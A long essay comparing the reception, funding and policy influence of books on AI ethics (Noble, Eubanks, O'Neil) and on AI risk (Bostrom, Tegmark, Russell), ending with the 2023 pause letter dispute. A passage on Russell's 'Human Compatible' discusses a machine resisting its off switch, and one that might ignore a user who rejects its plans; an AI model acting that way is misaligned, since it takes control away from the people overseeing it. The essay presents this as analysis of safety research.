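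Noble analyses a results page from 18 September 2011. According to an excerpt from the book in Time, "sugary" appears on the page twice, "hot", "teen" and "porn star" once each, and a vulgar noun for the girls four times. Noble had not typed "porn" or "sex". She had also read a lot of black feminist writing on the same laptop and had expected this to influence the results. She told Digital Trends that she tried "Asian girls" and "Latinas" over the following year and often got pornography for those too.

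In *Author's reply*, Noble recalls presenting this work at a 2010 conference where she was the only black person. A senior scholar answered angrily that maybe black women "just do more porn, because the algorithm can't be racist". Burns (2019), in *Book Review Symposium* for the radical geography journal *Antipode*, was excited by the book's promise but made a much more considerate version of the same objection. He suggested that racism already present in online information could partly explain the rankings. Noble replied that Google shows the public only "a slice, a racist and sexist slice" of itself, in this case the worldview of the pornography industry.

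Burns and Noble may both be right. Pornographers sort their pages by race, while a football team of black girls may just call itself a football team. A program that matched words and counted links could therefore bring up pornography for "black girls" even if none of its rules mentioned race. That would explain the result, but the result would still be unsuitable for a child, and Google chose to show it.

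Noble also thinks that Google tolerated such results because they were profitable, until they became a liability. The dates support the claim about liability better than the claim about profit. Google changed the results for "black girls" in 2012, about five months after Noble described the problem in *Bitch*, a feminist magazine, though she doesn't claim that her article caused the change. Google did not block explicit content from its advertising system until 2014, so it gave up the pornographic results while it could still sell pornographic advertisements.

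### What a dated screenshot can show

A screenshot proves that a page appeared on one screen on one day, but not how many other people saw the same page, or why. Noble admits that she used "only a handful of illustrative searches" and that she was describing a moment in the web's history. Google also adjusts results to the user, though she thought this made less difference than most people believed.

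Noble's comparisons vary in quality. On 25 January 2013 she recorded how Google completed the phrases "why are black women so" and "why are white women so". Only one word differed, so this was a fair test. But her image results for "ugly" are from January 2013 and those for "beautiful" are from December 2014, and Google could have changed its system in the 23 months between them.

Kabir Ali, a teenager in Virginia, made another fair comparison in June 2016. He posted a video of himself searching for images of "three black teenagers", which produced police mug shots. When he changed "black" to "white", he got wholesome pictures of smiling teenagers. The video spread within two days, and Google's results soon included a picture of a white teenager shown as a criminal and more wholesome pictures of black teenagers.

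Burns questioned Noble's methods as well as her explanation. In her reply, Noble compares her work to the close reading of a Beyoncé video, which a critic can interpret without knowing how the cameras worked. She adds that she cut the detailed chapters on method when she turned her dissertation into a book. The comparison is a good defence of her account of what the pages mean but a poor defence of any claim about how common they are, because every viewer of the video sees the same thing, while Google can show two people different pages and change both the next day.

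A systematic audit would run the same queries for many groups, from browsers with no history, in several places and on several days, and classify the results by a fixed rule. A Harvard researcher had already studied Google's advertisements more systematically. That study suggested that searches for names more common among African Americans brought up significantly more advertisements for criminal record checks, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Do Google search results reflect racial bias?*

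In July 2020 The Markup (2020), a nonprofit newsroom, tested the Keyword Planner, a Google tool that suggests search phrases to advertisers. The Independent's *Google made pornographic suggestions for ads targeted at women of colour* reports that Google's own filter classed 203 of the 435 suggested phrases, or 47%, as "adult ideas". Replacing "girls" with "boys" for the same ethnic groups produced the same phrases. The tool suggested nothing for "white girls" or "white boys".

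Google removed the phrases and pointed out that it might not have approved advertisements that used them. It did not explain the blank results for white children. Those results are hard to interpret, because a tool that returns no phrases does not reveal what it associates with a group. Somebody at Google may have blocked those two queries without thinking of the others, which would be the sort of neglect that Noble describes.

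The Markup also reported that by then an ordinary search for "black girls" led to nonprofits such as Black Girls Code. The old association had survived in an advertising tool that few people saw, eight years after Google fixed its ordinary search results. But the test covered only that tool, so it cannot show how often Google's search results were biased.

### A killer's search and a hairdresser's customers

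*Algorithms of Oppression* discusses Dylann Roof, who murdered nine black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In a manifesto, Roof traced his views on race to the death of Trayvon Martin, a black teenager whose killer a jury had acquitted. Roof had typed "black on White crime" into Google, and Noble stresses that he found the white nationalist Council of Conservative Citizens rather than the FBI's crime statistics.

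The evidence is the murderer Dylann Roof's own account of himself. He had no obvious reason to invent the search, but he may already have held the opinions he went looking for. White nationalists often use the phrase he said he searched for, so their pages were likely to match it. Noble ran a similar search and found similar sites, but she could not recover the page Roof saw.

The safer conclusion from this evidence is that a search engine gave Dylann Roof propaganda when he may have wanted facts, which would have been a serious failure even if he had never hurt anyone. Some readers have gone further than the evidence allows. Pacific Standard's *Dylann Roof's Fateful Google Search* treats the search as a neglected factor in the murders, and the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble* gives the massacre as an example of how biased search results can lead to violence.

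The book ends with an interview with Kandis, a black hairdresser in a prestigious college town who had relied on students hearing of her by word of mouth. The university retreated from affirmative action, the policy of recruiting minority students, at about the same time as customers began looking for businesses on the review site Yelp. Kandis could not afford to advertise there and became hard to find. Noble blames what she calls Yelp's "colorblind" way of organising businesses.

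Kandis is a good witness to what happened to her business, but she could not see how Yelp ranked her, and she had lost customers for two reasons at once. Her case also has no refused application to check, unlike Eubanks's Indiana cases. A white florist might have complained about the same fees. The interview shows well how much a small business may come to depend on a company that its owner can neither influence nor avoid.

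### Who should run a search engine

Google usually defended its results by saying that computers, not people, chose them. When searches for "Jew" led to anti-Semitic pages, it posted an explanation and suggested searching for "Jews" or "Jewish people" instead. The Anti-Defamation League said it was extremely pleased with the response. Noble still found a mixture of informative and anti-Semitic pages in 2012. In France and Germany, where selling Nazi memorabilia is illegal, Google had filtered such material out. Noble concludes that the company could remove harmful results when a law required it. She also objects that it did not tell users it had removed anything.

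Noble wants the United States to break up and regulate Google, and names the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, as the key agency. According to a review in Technology and Society, she also criticises the Federal Communications Commission for leaving people to prove that racist and sexist material has harmed them. She recognises that this would be difficult because American law protects most hate speech. She also wants people to have some right to have information about their past removed from search results.

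Noble argues that hiring more black programmers would not be enough, because it would make individuals responsible for a company's failings. She wants engineers to study history. When she taught engineering students at UCLA about racial stereotypes, they were stunned that no earlier course had mentioned the subject.

Noble's most ambitious proposal is a publicly owned search engine. The historian Marie Hicks, reviewing the book in American Scientist (2018), mentions publicly funded technology and search engines that show pornographic, commercial or racist material only to people who ask for it. A filter for pornography is fairly simple to design, but one for racism is much harder, because a historian's page about propaganda may contain the same words as the propaganda.

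A public search engine would have no advertisers, but it would still have to rank the same web, including the pornographers' 200 pages. It might also give the state a record of everything its citizens looked up. Noble's own history of libraries shows that public institutions can be prejudiced too. The Library of Congress once filed material on Asian Americans under "Yellow Peril", and students and librarians campaigned from 2014 to 2016 against its heading "illegal aliens".

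In her *Technology and Society* review, Rachelle Linner, who has a library degree and more than twenty years' experience at search software companies, draws a better argument from the same history. Outsiders can at least see a library's headings and get them corrected. This is a strong case for making search engines more open, but openness doesn't require public ownership, since a law could make a private company admit inspectors. Any search engine can also be only so open, because publishing its ranking formula would help people manipulate the rankings.

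### The historian and the blurb

The publisher's description of the book included the question "Run a Google search for 'black girls'—what will you find?" and gave "Big Booty" and other explicit terms as the answer. In early February 2018, Noble linked to this description on Twitter. Alexander Magoun, a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the world's largest professional association for technology, ran the search.

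Ferguson's column *In Search of Black and White*, which takes Magoun's side, lists the search results. The first page for "black girls" included Black Girls Code, a dance compilation, a video of a fight and an article about suicide among black children. The first page for "white girls" was entirely about the 2016 film *White Girl*. Magoun wrote from the IEEE History Center's account that the searches "don't quite match thesis".

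Noble answered politely that search results change and that her thesis did not depend on two of them, and she asked whether he had read the book. He said he was responding to the Amazon description. Other people were less polite, and some demanded that the IEEE dismiss him. The next day he apologised for his remarks about a book "which I have not read", and Noble accepted. The IEEE then deleted both the original message and the apology because it had authorised neither. Gizmodo (2018) found this infuriating in an organisation that exists to preserve the history of technology. The IEEE issued its own apology on 13 February.

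Magoun was right about the blurb, which used the present tense although Noble had recorded five and a half years earlier that pornography no longer led the results. But he wrote of the book's "thesis", which nobody can judge from its advertising. Ferguson presented the affair as a mob punishing a simple fact check. Noble told Gizmodo that it symbolised how often people dismiss research by women of colour.

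The dispute gave the book a good deal of publicity before its official release on 20 February. Flaherty (2018) covered it for Inside Higher Ed, which many academics read, and dh+lib's *Ideologies of Boring Things*, a recommendation for librarians in the digital humanities, also mentioned it. Nobody knows how many copies the book sold.

Digital Humanities Now's *Sexism, Twitter, and 'Algorithms of Oppression' (Round-Up)* (2018) includes a response by Colin Rhinesmith, who taught library science at Simmons. He urged men to stop questioning women of colour and to ask whether they might be wrong. That is sensible advice for someone who has not read the book, but it goes too far if it rules out checking a search result. Noble describes how audiences at her own talks often took out their phones to see what Google would show them that day.

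### Librarians first

Noble had readers in several university departments before her book was published. She had written for *The Black Scholar*, a Black studies journal, about Google's suggestions after Trayvon Martin's death, and for *Bitch* about women in search results. At a 2016 summit on AI that Kate Crawford helped to organise with the White House, Noble sat beside Cathy O'Neil and joined a working group on inequality. Julia Angwin of ProPublica also attended. People the public would later associate with AI ethics were therefore already meeting more than a year before Noble's book appeared.

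In her *Antipode* reply, Noble says the field had grown quickly. As a graduate student, she had trouble finding four scholars who could supervise this kind of work, but by 2019 that was no longer difficult. She credits a decade of research by many people and the visible damage done by digital platforms. Her explanation agrees with Bo and colleagues' account of how AI ethics gained momentum.

Librarians had a particular reason to read Noble, because she criticised their catalogues and defended their profession against a company that was replacing it. Purdue University's libraries founded a lecture series on data, and she gave its first lecture in October 2018, according to the university's *Critically acclaimed author of ‘Algorithms of Oppression’ speaks on campus* (2018). The academic publisher De Gruyter Brill's page for the book quotes praise from New England's archivists and the education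 journal *Teachers College Record*.

Reviewers disagreed about whether readers outside universities could follow the prose. Linner found terms such as "hegemonic control" and "neoliberalism" tiresome and thought they weakened the argument. Filipowich, in his review *Safiya Umoja Noble's Algorithms of Oppression*, thought Noble seldom fell into jargon, but he was a doctoral student in communications writing for a games studies journal and probably already knew such terms. He found the middle chapters repetitive but was glad that Noble had written a book rather than an article, because "there is social power in a study distributed as a book".

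The wider press did cover the book. Cordelia Fine reviewed it alongside *Automating Inequality* in the *Financial Times*, and Howard's *The Surprising Reason Why All Google Searches Aren't Created Equal* (2018) introduced it to readers of Colorlines, a magazine about racial justice. By 2020 journalists were using Noble as a guide to their own work, and the Reuters Institute's *Report on tax evasion and listen to women of colour* (2020) collected her advice on how to cover technology companies.

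In September 2021 the MacArthur Foundation awarded Noble a fellowship, a large grant without conditions. The book probably helped her win, since the foundation's description of her work starts with it, though the award recognised her whole career. Social Science Bites (2024) notes that in 2022 she became the first winner of a digital civil rights award from Archewell and the NAACP, the oldest large civil rights organisation in the United States. These supporters belonged to general philanthropy and the civil rights movement, not to effective altruism. But in her statement for the MacArthur Foundation, Noble asked how to undo "the making of autonomous AI systems that threaten life on the planet".

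Readers now apply the book to systems that did not exist when Noble wrote it. Jones (2025), who teaches middle-school science in Illinois, cites the European Union's AI Act and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in *Review of Algorithms of Oppression*. Inoue and Senk invited Noble onto *My Robot Teacher*, a podcast about AI in education, to discuss chatbots in the classroom, and told listeners that her book had destroyed the idea that algorithms are neutral.

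## Who took up the ethics books, and how the two readerships compare

On 10 January 2017, four months after O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a group of donors announced a $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay's founder, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each.

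The donors named none of the five books in the fund's announcement, Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The date is consistent with O'Neil's influence, and Hoffman worried in the announcement about hidden code behind decisions in education and criminal justice, two of her subjects. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), consultants who evaluated the fund, trace its planning to 2016 and list other events of that year, including the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot, Britain's vote to leave the European Union, the American presidential election and ProPublica's investigation of risk scores. If any one publication on algorithmic bias prompted the fund, ProPublica's is more likely than O'Neil's book, since it came out months earlier and the evaluators mention it.

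The donors had talked about loans, jobs and bias, but some journalists described the fund as protection against a robot uprising. Inverse's *LinkedIn's Co-Founder Wants to Stop Bad A.I. From Taking Over* said its purpose was "making sure that the machines don't take over and create a dystopian hellscape". Futurism's *Industry Giants Are Devoting Millions to Make a Moral AI* mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, but only to assure readers it wasn't coming. Two articles are a small sample, but they suggest that in early 2017 the fear Musk had publicised was still the easiest way to explain any worry about AI.

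### Where the fund's money went

The fund made its first grants in July 2017, totalling $7.6 million, to nine organisations. According to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, $5.9 million went to the Media Lab itself and to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet. The other seven shared $1.7 million. They included AI Now, the institute that Crawford and Whittaker founded; Data & Society (2017), a New York research institute; and a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning.

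By 2022 the fund had given $23.3 million, a lot of money for AI ethics, to 39 organisations. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center, both at famous universities, received 62% of it. Rather little went to the campaigners who used the books. AI Now received $662,000, less than 3%, and four advocacy organisations together received about 5%.

The fund also supported people from the other community. It gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford, to survey AI researchers and the American public. Hoffman had been one of OpenAI's first donors, and Tegmark counted the fund as part of his own movement. The grant was only about 1% of the total, but it shows that these donors did not think they had to choose between the two concerns.

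Several of the smaller grants had visible results. The organisers of the fairness conference used $166,714 to turn a small workshop into a separate annual meeting, now called ACM FAccT. One of them told the evaluators that it helped make the subject respectable in technical fields that had not taken it seriously. The Markup, the newsroom that later found pornographic suggestions in Google's advertising tool, started with $750,000 from the fund and had raised $25 million by the end of the grant. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts used part of its $500,000 to hire a lawyer, and then helped win bans on government face surveillance in eight cities and towns.

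### Ford and MacArthur

Older foundations paid for AI ethics directly. In October 2017, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for a post at AI Now to guide research on AI and civil rights. That same month, O'Neil wrote that people like her had no money. The MacArthur Foundation's *New York University*, a list of grants to that university, shows a much larger award to AI Now in 2017. The Sloan Foundation's *New York University* records almost $2 million in 2019 for research on the data that developers use to train and test AI.

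| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | AI Now | $1,500,000 | General support for just over four years |
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | Cornell University | $900,000 | Research on AI's social effects |
| 2017 | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $250,000 | A post concerned with civil rights |
| 2018 | MacArthur Foundation | Data & Society | $600,000 | General support |
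| 2019 | Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $212,000 | Research and public awareness |
| 2019 | Ford Foundation | AI Now | $250,000 | Policy research on rights and liberties |
| 2019 | Sloan Foundation | New York University | $1,999,053 | Research on training and test data |
| 2019–2020 | Ford Foundation | Data & Society | $750,000 | General support |
| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | Data & Society | $900,000 | General support for three years |
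| 2020 | Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $121,330 | Research and public awareness |

These ten grants come to about $7.5 million. Open Philanthropy had given roughly as much to AI risk by September 2016, mostly to one centre. Ford and MacArthur mention no book in the descriptions of their grants to AI Now and Data & Society. The grants match the ethics books in subject and date, but the foundations had taken up the subject earlier. MacArthur gave Data & Society $1,275,000 in 2014, two years before O'Neil's book. Of that, $400,000 was for a study of software that makes judgements in place of human managers, in fields such as medicine and finance. In 2016, before Noble's book came out, MacArthur also gave $25,000 towards the first AI Now symposium, apparently the meeting at which Noble sat beside O'Neil.

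Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society* (2021) traces the foundation's work on biased algorithms to a set of civil rights principles for "big data" that advocates drew up in February 2014, five months before *Superintelligence*. By 2021 Ford's technology programme had a budget of $14 million a year, plus a three-year, $50 million fund to bring people with technical skills into public service. Only part of this money went to AI ethics, because the programme also campaigned for cheaper broadband and against online surveillance.

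MacArthur named one of the five books in its description of Noble's 2021 fellowship, but only after it had made the grants in the table. Its technology programme's strategy statement, *Technology in the Public Interest*, credits "a growing body" of research on bias without naming anyone. Noble's work is surely part of that body, but there is no sign of an account like Karnofsky's of how the reception of *Superintelligence* changed his mind. Perhaps no programme officer wrote one, or perhaps none needed persuading, since a biased hiring program was a new form of a familiar problem for a foundation that had worked on civil rights for decades.

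This is fairly strong evidence that the two communities had separate funding before they had famous books. The foundations have also continued their funding. MacArthur has since announced another $2 million for AI Now, for work on national security and AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a joint programme of several foundations.

### What officials cited

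Laws on algorithms often resemble the ethics books, but many other people were making the same complaints, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the books influenced the laws. James Vacca, who sponsored New York City's 2018 law setting up a task force on automated decisions, said that ProPublica's investigation had inspired him. O'Neil lived in the city and her book was well known there, but Vacca's own explanation is better evidence of what prompted the law than either of those facts.

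The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2019, would have required large companies to check their automated systems for bias. O'Neil had called for such audits, but in April 2018 AI Now had published a practical scheme for "algorithmic impact assessments", which set out what public agencies should examine before using a system. A legislator's staff could adapt that scheme far more easily than O'Neil's book of stories about teachers and prisoners. AI Now also reported in 2018 that Canada's government had proposed requiring these assessments for all its automated decision systems.

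In October 2022, after a year of public consultation, the Biden administration's Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The chapter *Algorithmic Discrimination Protections* describes a model that more than 500 universities used to predict which students would drop out. The model took race directly into account, and black students were up to four times as likely as similar white students to get a high-risk rating. The case would have fitted easily into *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but also into a civil rights lawsuit, so the resemblance can't show whose work had persuaded the drafters. In 2023 MacArthur gave Data & Society $40,000 for research and policy work on putting the Blueprint into practice.

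The fund's evaluators found official documents that cite its grantees. British regulators cited research from the Oxford Internet Institute, a grantee, in reports on hiring and on explaining automated decisions. The British government's reply to a parliamentary committee on AI cited both Data & Society, from the AI ethics community, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, from the AI risk community.

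Etulain and colleagues relied largely on what grantees told them, and grantees had good reason to mention their successes. About a quarter of the organisations could link their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. In nearly all these cases, the work that helped was a paper, a briefing, a lawsuit or a campaign. An official may well read O'Neil at home but cite a technical report at work, and a search for citations would then miss her influence. The same is true of Bostrom, and Galanos's chronology of warnings can't supply the missing evidence.

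### How four names became "a new common sense"

Reviewers soon began to group the ethics books together. In July 2018 The Society Pages' *Algorithms Everywhere* (2018) recommended Noble and Eubanks together with *If...Then*, by the media scholar Taina Bucher. That autumn the reviewer in American Scientist (2018) described "a sizable stack of books" on the misuse of data and AI. She paired Noble's book with Meredith Broussard's *Artificial Unintelligence* and brought in Eubanks for comparison. The selections differed, but both included Noble and Eubanks and focused on what existing systems did to people.

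In the autumn of 2024, a reviewer in Boston Review treated the group as an established school of thought. "A new common sense has emerged regarding the perils of predictive algorithms," the reviewer wrote (2024), crediting Noble, O'Neil, Eubanks and Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist whose *Race After Technology* came out in 2019. The reviewer used O'Neil's title to sum up this view, which holds that predictive tools copy old prejudices, escape public control and present their makers' values as neutral facts.

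People often quote passages like this as proof of a book's triumph, but the reviewer went on to criticise the consensus. The article reviews *Algorithms for the People*, by Josh Simons, a political theorist and British Labour MP. Simons uses Eubanks's account of Allegheny County and imagines the screening tool displacing a kind, well-informed caseworker. The reviewer asks why anyone should expect the caseworker to be kind, and cites Dorothy Roberts, who has described caseworkers searching poor families' homes with the police, usually without a warrant. Roberts's work can support either side, since she condemns the agency whether or not it uses a computer.

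The reviewer thinks that using a model forces officials to state what they are trying to achieve, which makes their choices easier to examine and change. Allegheny County's experience partly supports this. Researchers could calculate what the tool would have done alone only because it gave every family a score, and nobody can run the same test on a caseworker's intuition. But a model doesn't guarantee scrutiny, since the county refused to give Eubanks the tool's weights.

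The phrase "common sense" comes from one reviewer in a political magazine whose readers are educated and mostly left-leaning. It shows that by 2024 the four authors could represent a whole body of criticism to outsiders. People inside the field had found it much harder to describe. When the fund's evaluators asked whether there was an AI ethics community, some grantees said it definitely existed, while an organiser of the fairness conference called the wider field "a morass" and had no idea how to define it.

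Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias* had helped to create that picture. It premiered at Sundance in January 2020 and came to Netflix the next year. Its central figure is Joy Buolamwini, who discovered as a researcher at the MIT Media Lab that face-detection software worked on her dark skin only when she put on a white mask. O'Neil, Noble and Eubanks, who wrote the three ethics books, all appear as experts, so viewers met them within an hour and a half as participants in one story. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which Ford was supporting at the time partly to raise public awareness through "creative science communication projects".

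Many more people probably saw Kantayya's film than read Noble or Eubanks, though there are no good figures to test this. If so, part of what the public remembers of the books may come from the film. Urban's blog posts had done something similar for Bostrom, but they retold the argument of a single book. Kantayya brought several authors together around a new example, which none of them had written about in the books that made them known.

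### Best-seller lists and other poor measures

No set of sales totals allows a ranking of the five books. Best-seller lists are a weak substitute because they record how a book sold against its competitors for only a week or a month.

| Book | Full years on sale by December 2026 | *New York Times* lists |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 12 | Science, 17th, August 2014; nonfiction e-books, top 25, August 2014 |
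| *Weapons of Math Destruction* | 10 | Best-seller, position unclear |
| *Life 3.0* | 9 | Hardback nonfiction, two weeks, 2017; business, September and October 2017 |
| *Automating Inequality* | 8 | None known |
| *Algorithms of Oppression* | 8 | None known |

Tegmark's two weeks on the hardback list are the most impressive entry, since he was competing with memoirs and political books. A book could place seventeenth among science books with far fewer sales. Eubanks's book probably missed the lists, because publishers usually mention that a book is a best-seller. The publisher's description of O'Neil's book on the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing opens with "NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER", while the description of Eubanks's book on Goodreads opens with six endorsements instead.

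The lists do not divide neatly between the two concerns, since O'Neil and Tegmark both reached a wide public.

In early 2026 Goodreads showed 2,821 ratings for *Automating Inequality*, three quarters of them four or five stars, and 376 written reviews. Another 14,344 members had marked it as a book they wanted to read, about five times as many as had rated it, so measures of interest that don't require reading can overstate a book's readership. These counts also keep growing, so a fair comparison of the five books would have to use figures from the same day and allow for *Superintelligence* having come out three and a half years before *Automating Inequality*. It would still cover only people who use Goodreads.

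The written reviews show more clearly what sort of book readers thought they had read. The most prominent Goodreads review of Eubanks, from January 2018, is largely about poverty. The reviewer recalls losing an apartment while waiting for workers' compensation and losing a driving licence over child support he could not afford. He recommends the book as a companion to *White Trash*, a history of America's white poor, and thinks it belongs in courses on poverty and public policy. Another reviewer treats it as a reason to be angry at the political right. Neither writes about artificial intelligence as such.

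O'Neil's readers on LibraryThing argued more about technology. One, a former mathematician, thought her naive for believing the models could be fixed. Another complained that she blamed data for the misconduct of businesses, and compared data to fire, which can warm a house or burn it down. A member recommended reading her together with *Everybody Lies*, a more cheerful book about what internet searches reveal. These few enthusiasts are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the ethics books did not have a single readership either. Some people came to them out of an interest in poverty and others out of an interest in big data. Reviewers and film-makers later presented them as books about AI.

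Course lists and scholarly citations could show which disciplines adopted each book, but totals from either can mislead. Open Syllabus, a database of university reading lists, counts a title whether a class reads all of it or one chapter. Sociologists and media scholars assign whole books more often than computer scientists do, so a total across all subjects would probably favour Noble and Eubanks even if engineers had read Bostrom just as eagerly. Differences between disciplines also distort citation totals, and many scholars cite a famous book in an opening sentence without using its argument. A useful comparison would stay within one discipline, for example by counting how often computer scientists cite O'Neil and Bostrom in the same paper.

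### Did the same people read both?

Some people read books from both groups. Ernest Davis reviewed both Bostrom and Eubanks, and a member of LessWrong reviewed O'Neil. To find out how common this was, a researcher would need records of individual readers and would have to decide what to compare them with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has a million members, of whom 20,000 have read *Superintelligence* and 30,000 have read *Weapons of Math Destruction*. If the choices were unrelated, the expected number who had read both would be:

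20,000 × 30,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 600

Now suppose the real overlap were 3,000 members. Bostrom's readers would then be five times as likely as the average member to have read O'Neil, but 85% of them would not have read her, so the two books could accurately be said to have either a shared public or separate ones. Some overlap would be unsurprising, since people who read serious books about technology are likely to read more than one, and it would not show that they supported both causes.

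A better test would check whether Bostrom's readers were less likely to read O'Neil than readers of some other demanding book about technology were. If so, that would be evidence that the two books had divided the public, or that it was already divided. Many Goodreads members make their shelves public, so someone could do the calculation.

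## What became of the two public identities, 2019–2026

In October 2019, twenty months after Noble's book came out, Viking published Russell's *Human Compatible* for general readers. The book restated the control problem as a mistake in how computer scientists design programs. Many of those scientists had learned AI from Russell's textbook, so Galanos's complaint about outsiders frightening the public did not apply to him.

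### A machine that doubts its orders

Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. Russell calls this the "standard model" and thinks it is dangerous, because nobody can write down everything people care about. He proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do.

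The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a robot wants to book a hotel for its owner and estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books at once, the average result is +10. If it shows her the plan first and leaves her free to switch it off, she will stop it whenever the value is below zero, which happens 40% of the time. The other bookings are worth +30 on average, so the value of asking first is:

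0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The robot does better by its own standard if the human keeps control of the off switch. Bostrom's machine resisted being switched off because it was certain of its goal.

The robot has an incentive to ask its user only while it is unsure what she likes. As it learns, asking helps less, and if she often rejects good plans by mistake, the robot may do better by ignoring her. It also matters whose preferences count. Russell discusses machines that serve many people at once, but a hiring program that faithfully deferred to Kroger could still have turned Kyle Behm away.

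Russell gave present harms more space than Bostrom had. His chapter on the misuses of AI takes up 29 of the book's 352 pages. According to The Next Web, he discusses fake video, autonomous weapons and software that nudges people's opinions. Like the dangers Tegmark chose, these could affect almost any reader.

Russell's best example of a bad objective was maximising clicks on social media, which billions of people already used. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of his account, a program with this objective can show people what they like, or it can gradually change them into people who spend more time on the platform. Russell thinks political polarisation follows, although nobody at the company wanted it. Researchers still disagree about how much these programs change anyone's beliefs. Bostrom had called the Flash Crash a digression, whereas Russell treated a failure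 in a working product as part of the case for AI risk.

Some admirers of Russell's *Human Compatible* were familiar. Publicity on the bookseller Akademika's site quotes Musk calling it "worth reading", the phrase he had used for Bostrom's book and Tegmark's. The Apple Books sales page quotes Tegmark and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. But Russell also reached officials and a broadcaster. IberLibro carries praise from Tabitha Goldstaub, then head of the British government's AI Council, and a later edition on OverDrive introduces Russell as the 2021 lecturer in the BBC's Reith series of radio talks for a general audience. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* adapts a chapter of the book for engineers.

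Some critics accepted only part of Stuart Russell's argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed the book for *Nature*. In the passage that Book Marks reproduces, he praises Russell for treating misuse "incisively" but remains unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" will ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar objection in *The New York Times*. Russell seems to have widened the audience for AI risk without winning over people who doubted that superintelligence was coming.

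### Twelve citations and a reply

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the quarrel moved from books to open letters. The most famous is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released in late March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It eventually had 31,810 signatures.

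The institute wrote that such systems could pose profound risks to society, "as shown by extensive research", and listed twelve works in a note. Four of them are books for general readers: *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0*, *Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* (2020), in which Brian Christian covers both biased risk scores and the control of advanced AI. The list does not include the books by O'Neil, Eubanks and Noble. This may mean little, because books about teachers, welfare and search engines had little relevance to a letter about language models.

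The note does include research from AI ethics, most prominently *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harm that large language models can do, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru had left Google in a dispute over the paper. Its authors did not support the letter and responded to it within days.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology. In their view, the real harms were the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration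 of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and immigrants, artists and gig workers to have a say.

They also wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which overstates a good point. The institute had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and it wanted independent audits and liability for harm caused by AI. O'Neil could have made the last two demands. But the letter presented nearly all the harm as something still to come and described nobody a system had already hurt. They noticed the same problem in a footnote, which lists eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society has paused, although eugenics has already injured a great many people.

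Margaret Mitchell, another author of the parrots paper, told reporters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* also includes an objection from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had tried to connect the two concerns. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued that existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity, for example by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change. She told Reuters that AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this. The institute had cited her for the general claim that AI is dangerous, but her argument was about present systems and the letter concentrated on future ones.

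Tegmark answered that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention, as he had said at Asilomar, and that a citation meant only that a work supported one sentence. That is normal scholarly practice, but people read an open letter partly for the names attached to it, so the cited researchers had some reason to feel that he had recruited them without asking.

### Two factions, or three, or four

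The picture of two hostile camps predates both ChatGPT and the letter. Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described the camps to Vox readers in August 2022 and called them deeply divided. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) came out on the day of Gebru and Bender's reply. Journalists disagreed on the number of factions. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three, and ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) described four: AI safety, believers in human-level AI, "doomers" and ethicists.

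The ITPro Today guide tells readers whom to associate with each group. Under AI safety it mentions *Superintelligence* and the trillions of future people whom a safe machine might make possible. Under ethicists it names Gebru, her co-authors and two younger researchers, Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji. O'Neil, Eubanks and Noble do not appear. The twelve citations in the pause letter show the same pattern. In 2023 Bostrom's nine-year-old book could still represent AI risk, but Gebru, her co-authors and their paper about language models had begun to represent AI ethics.

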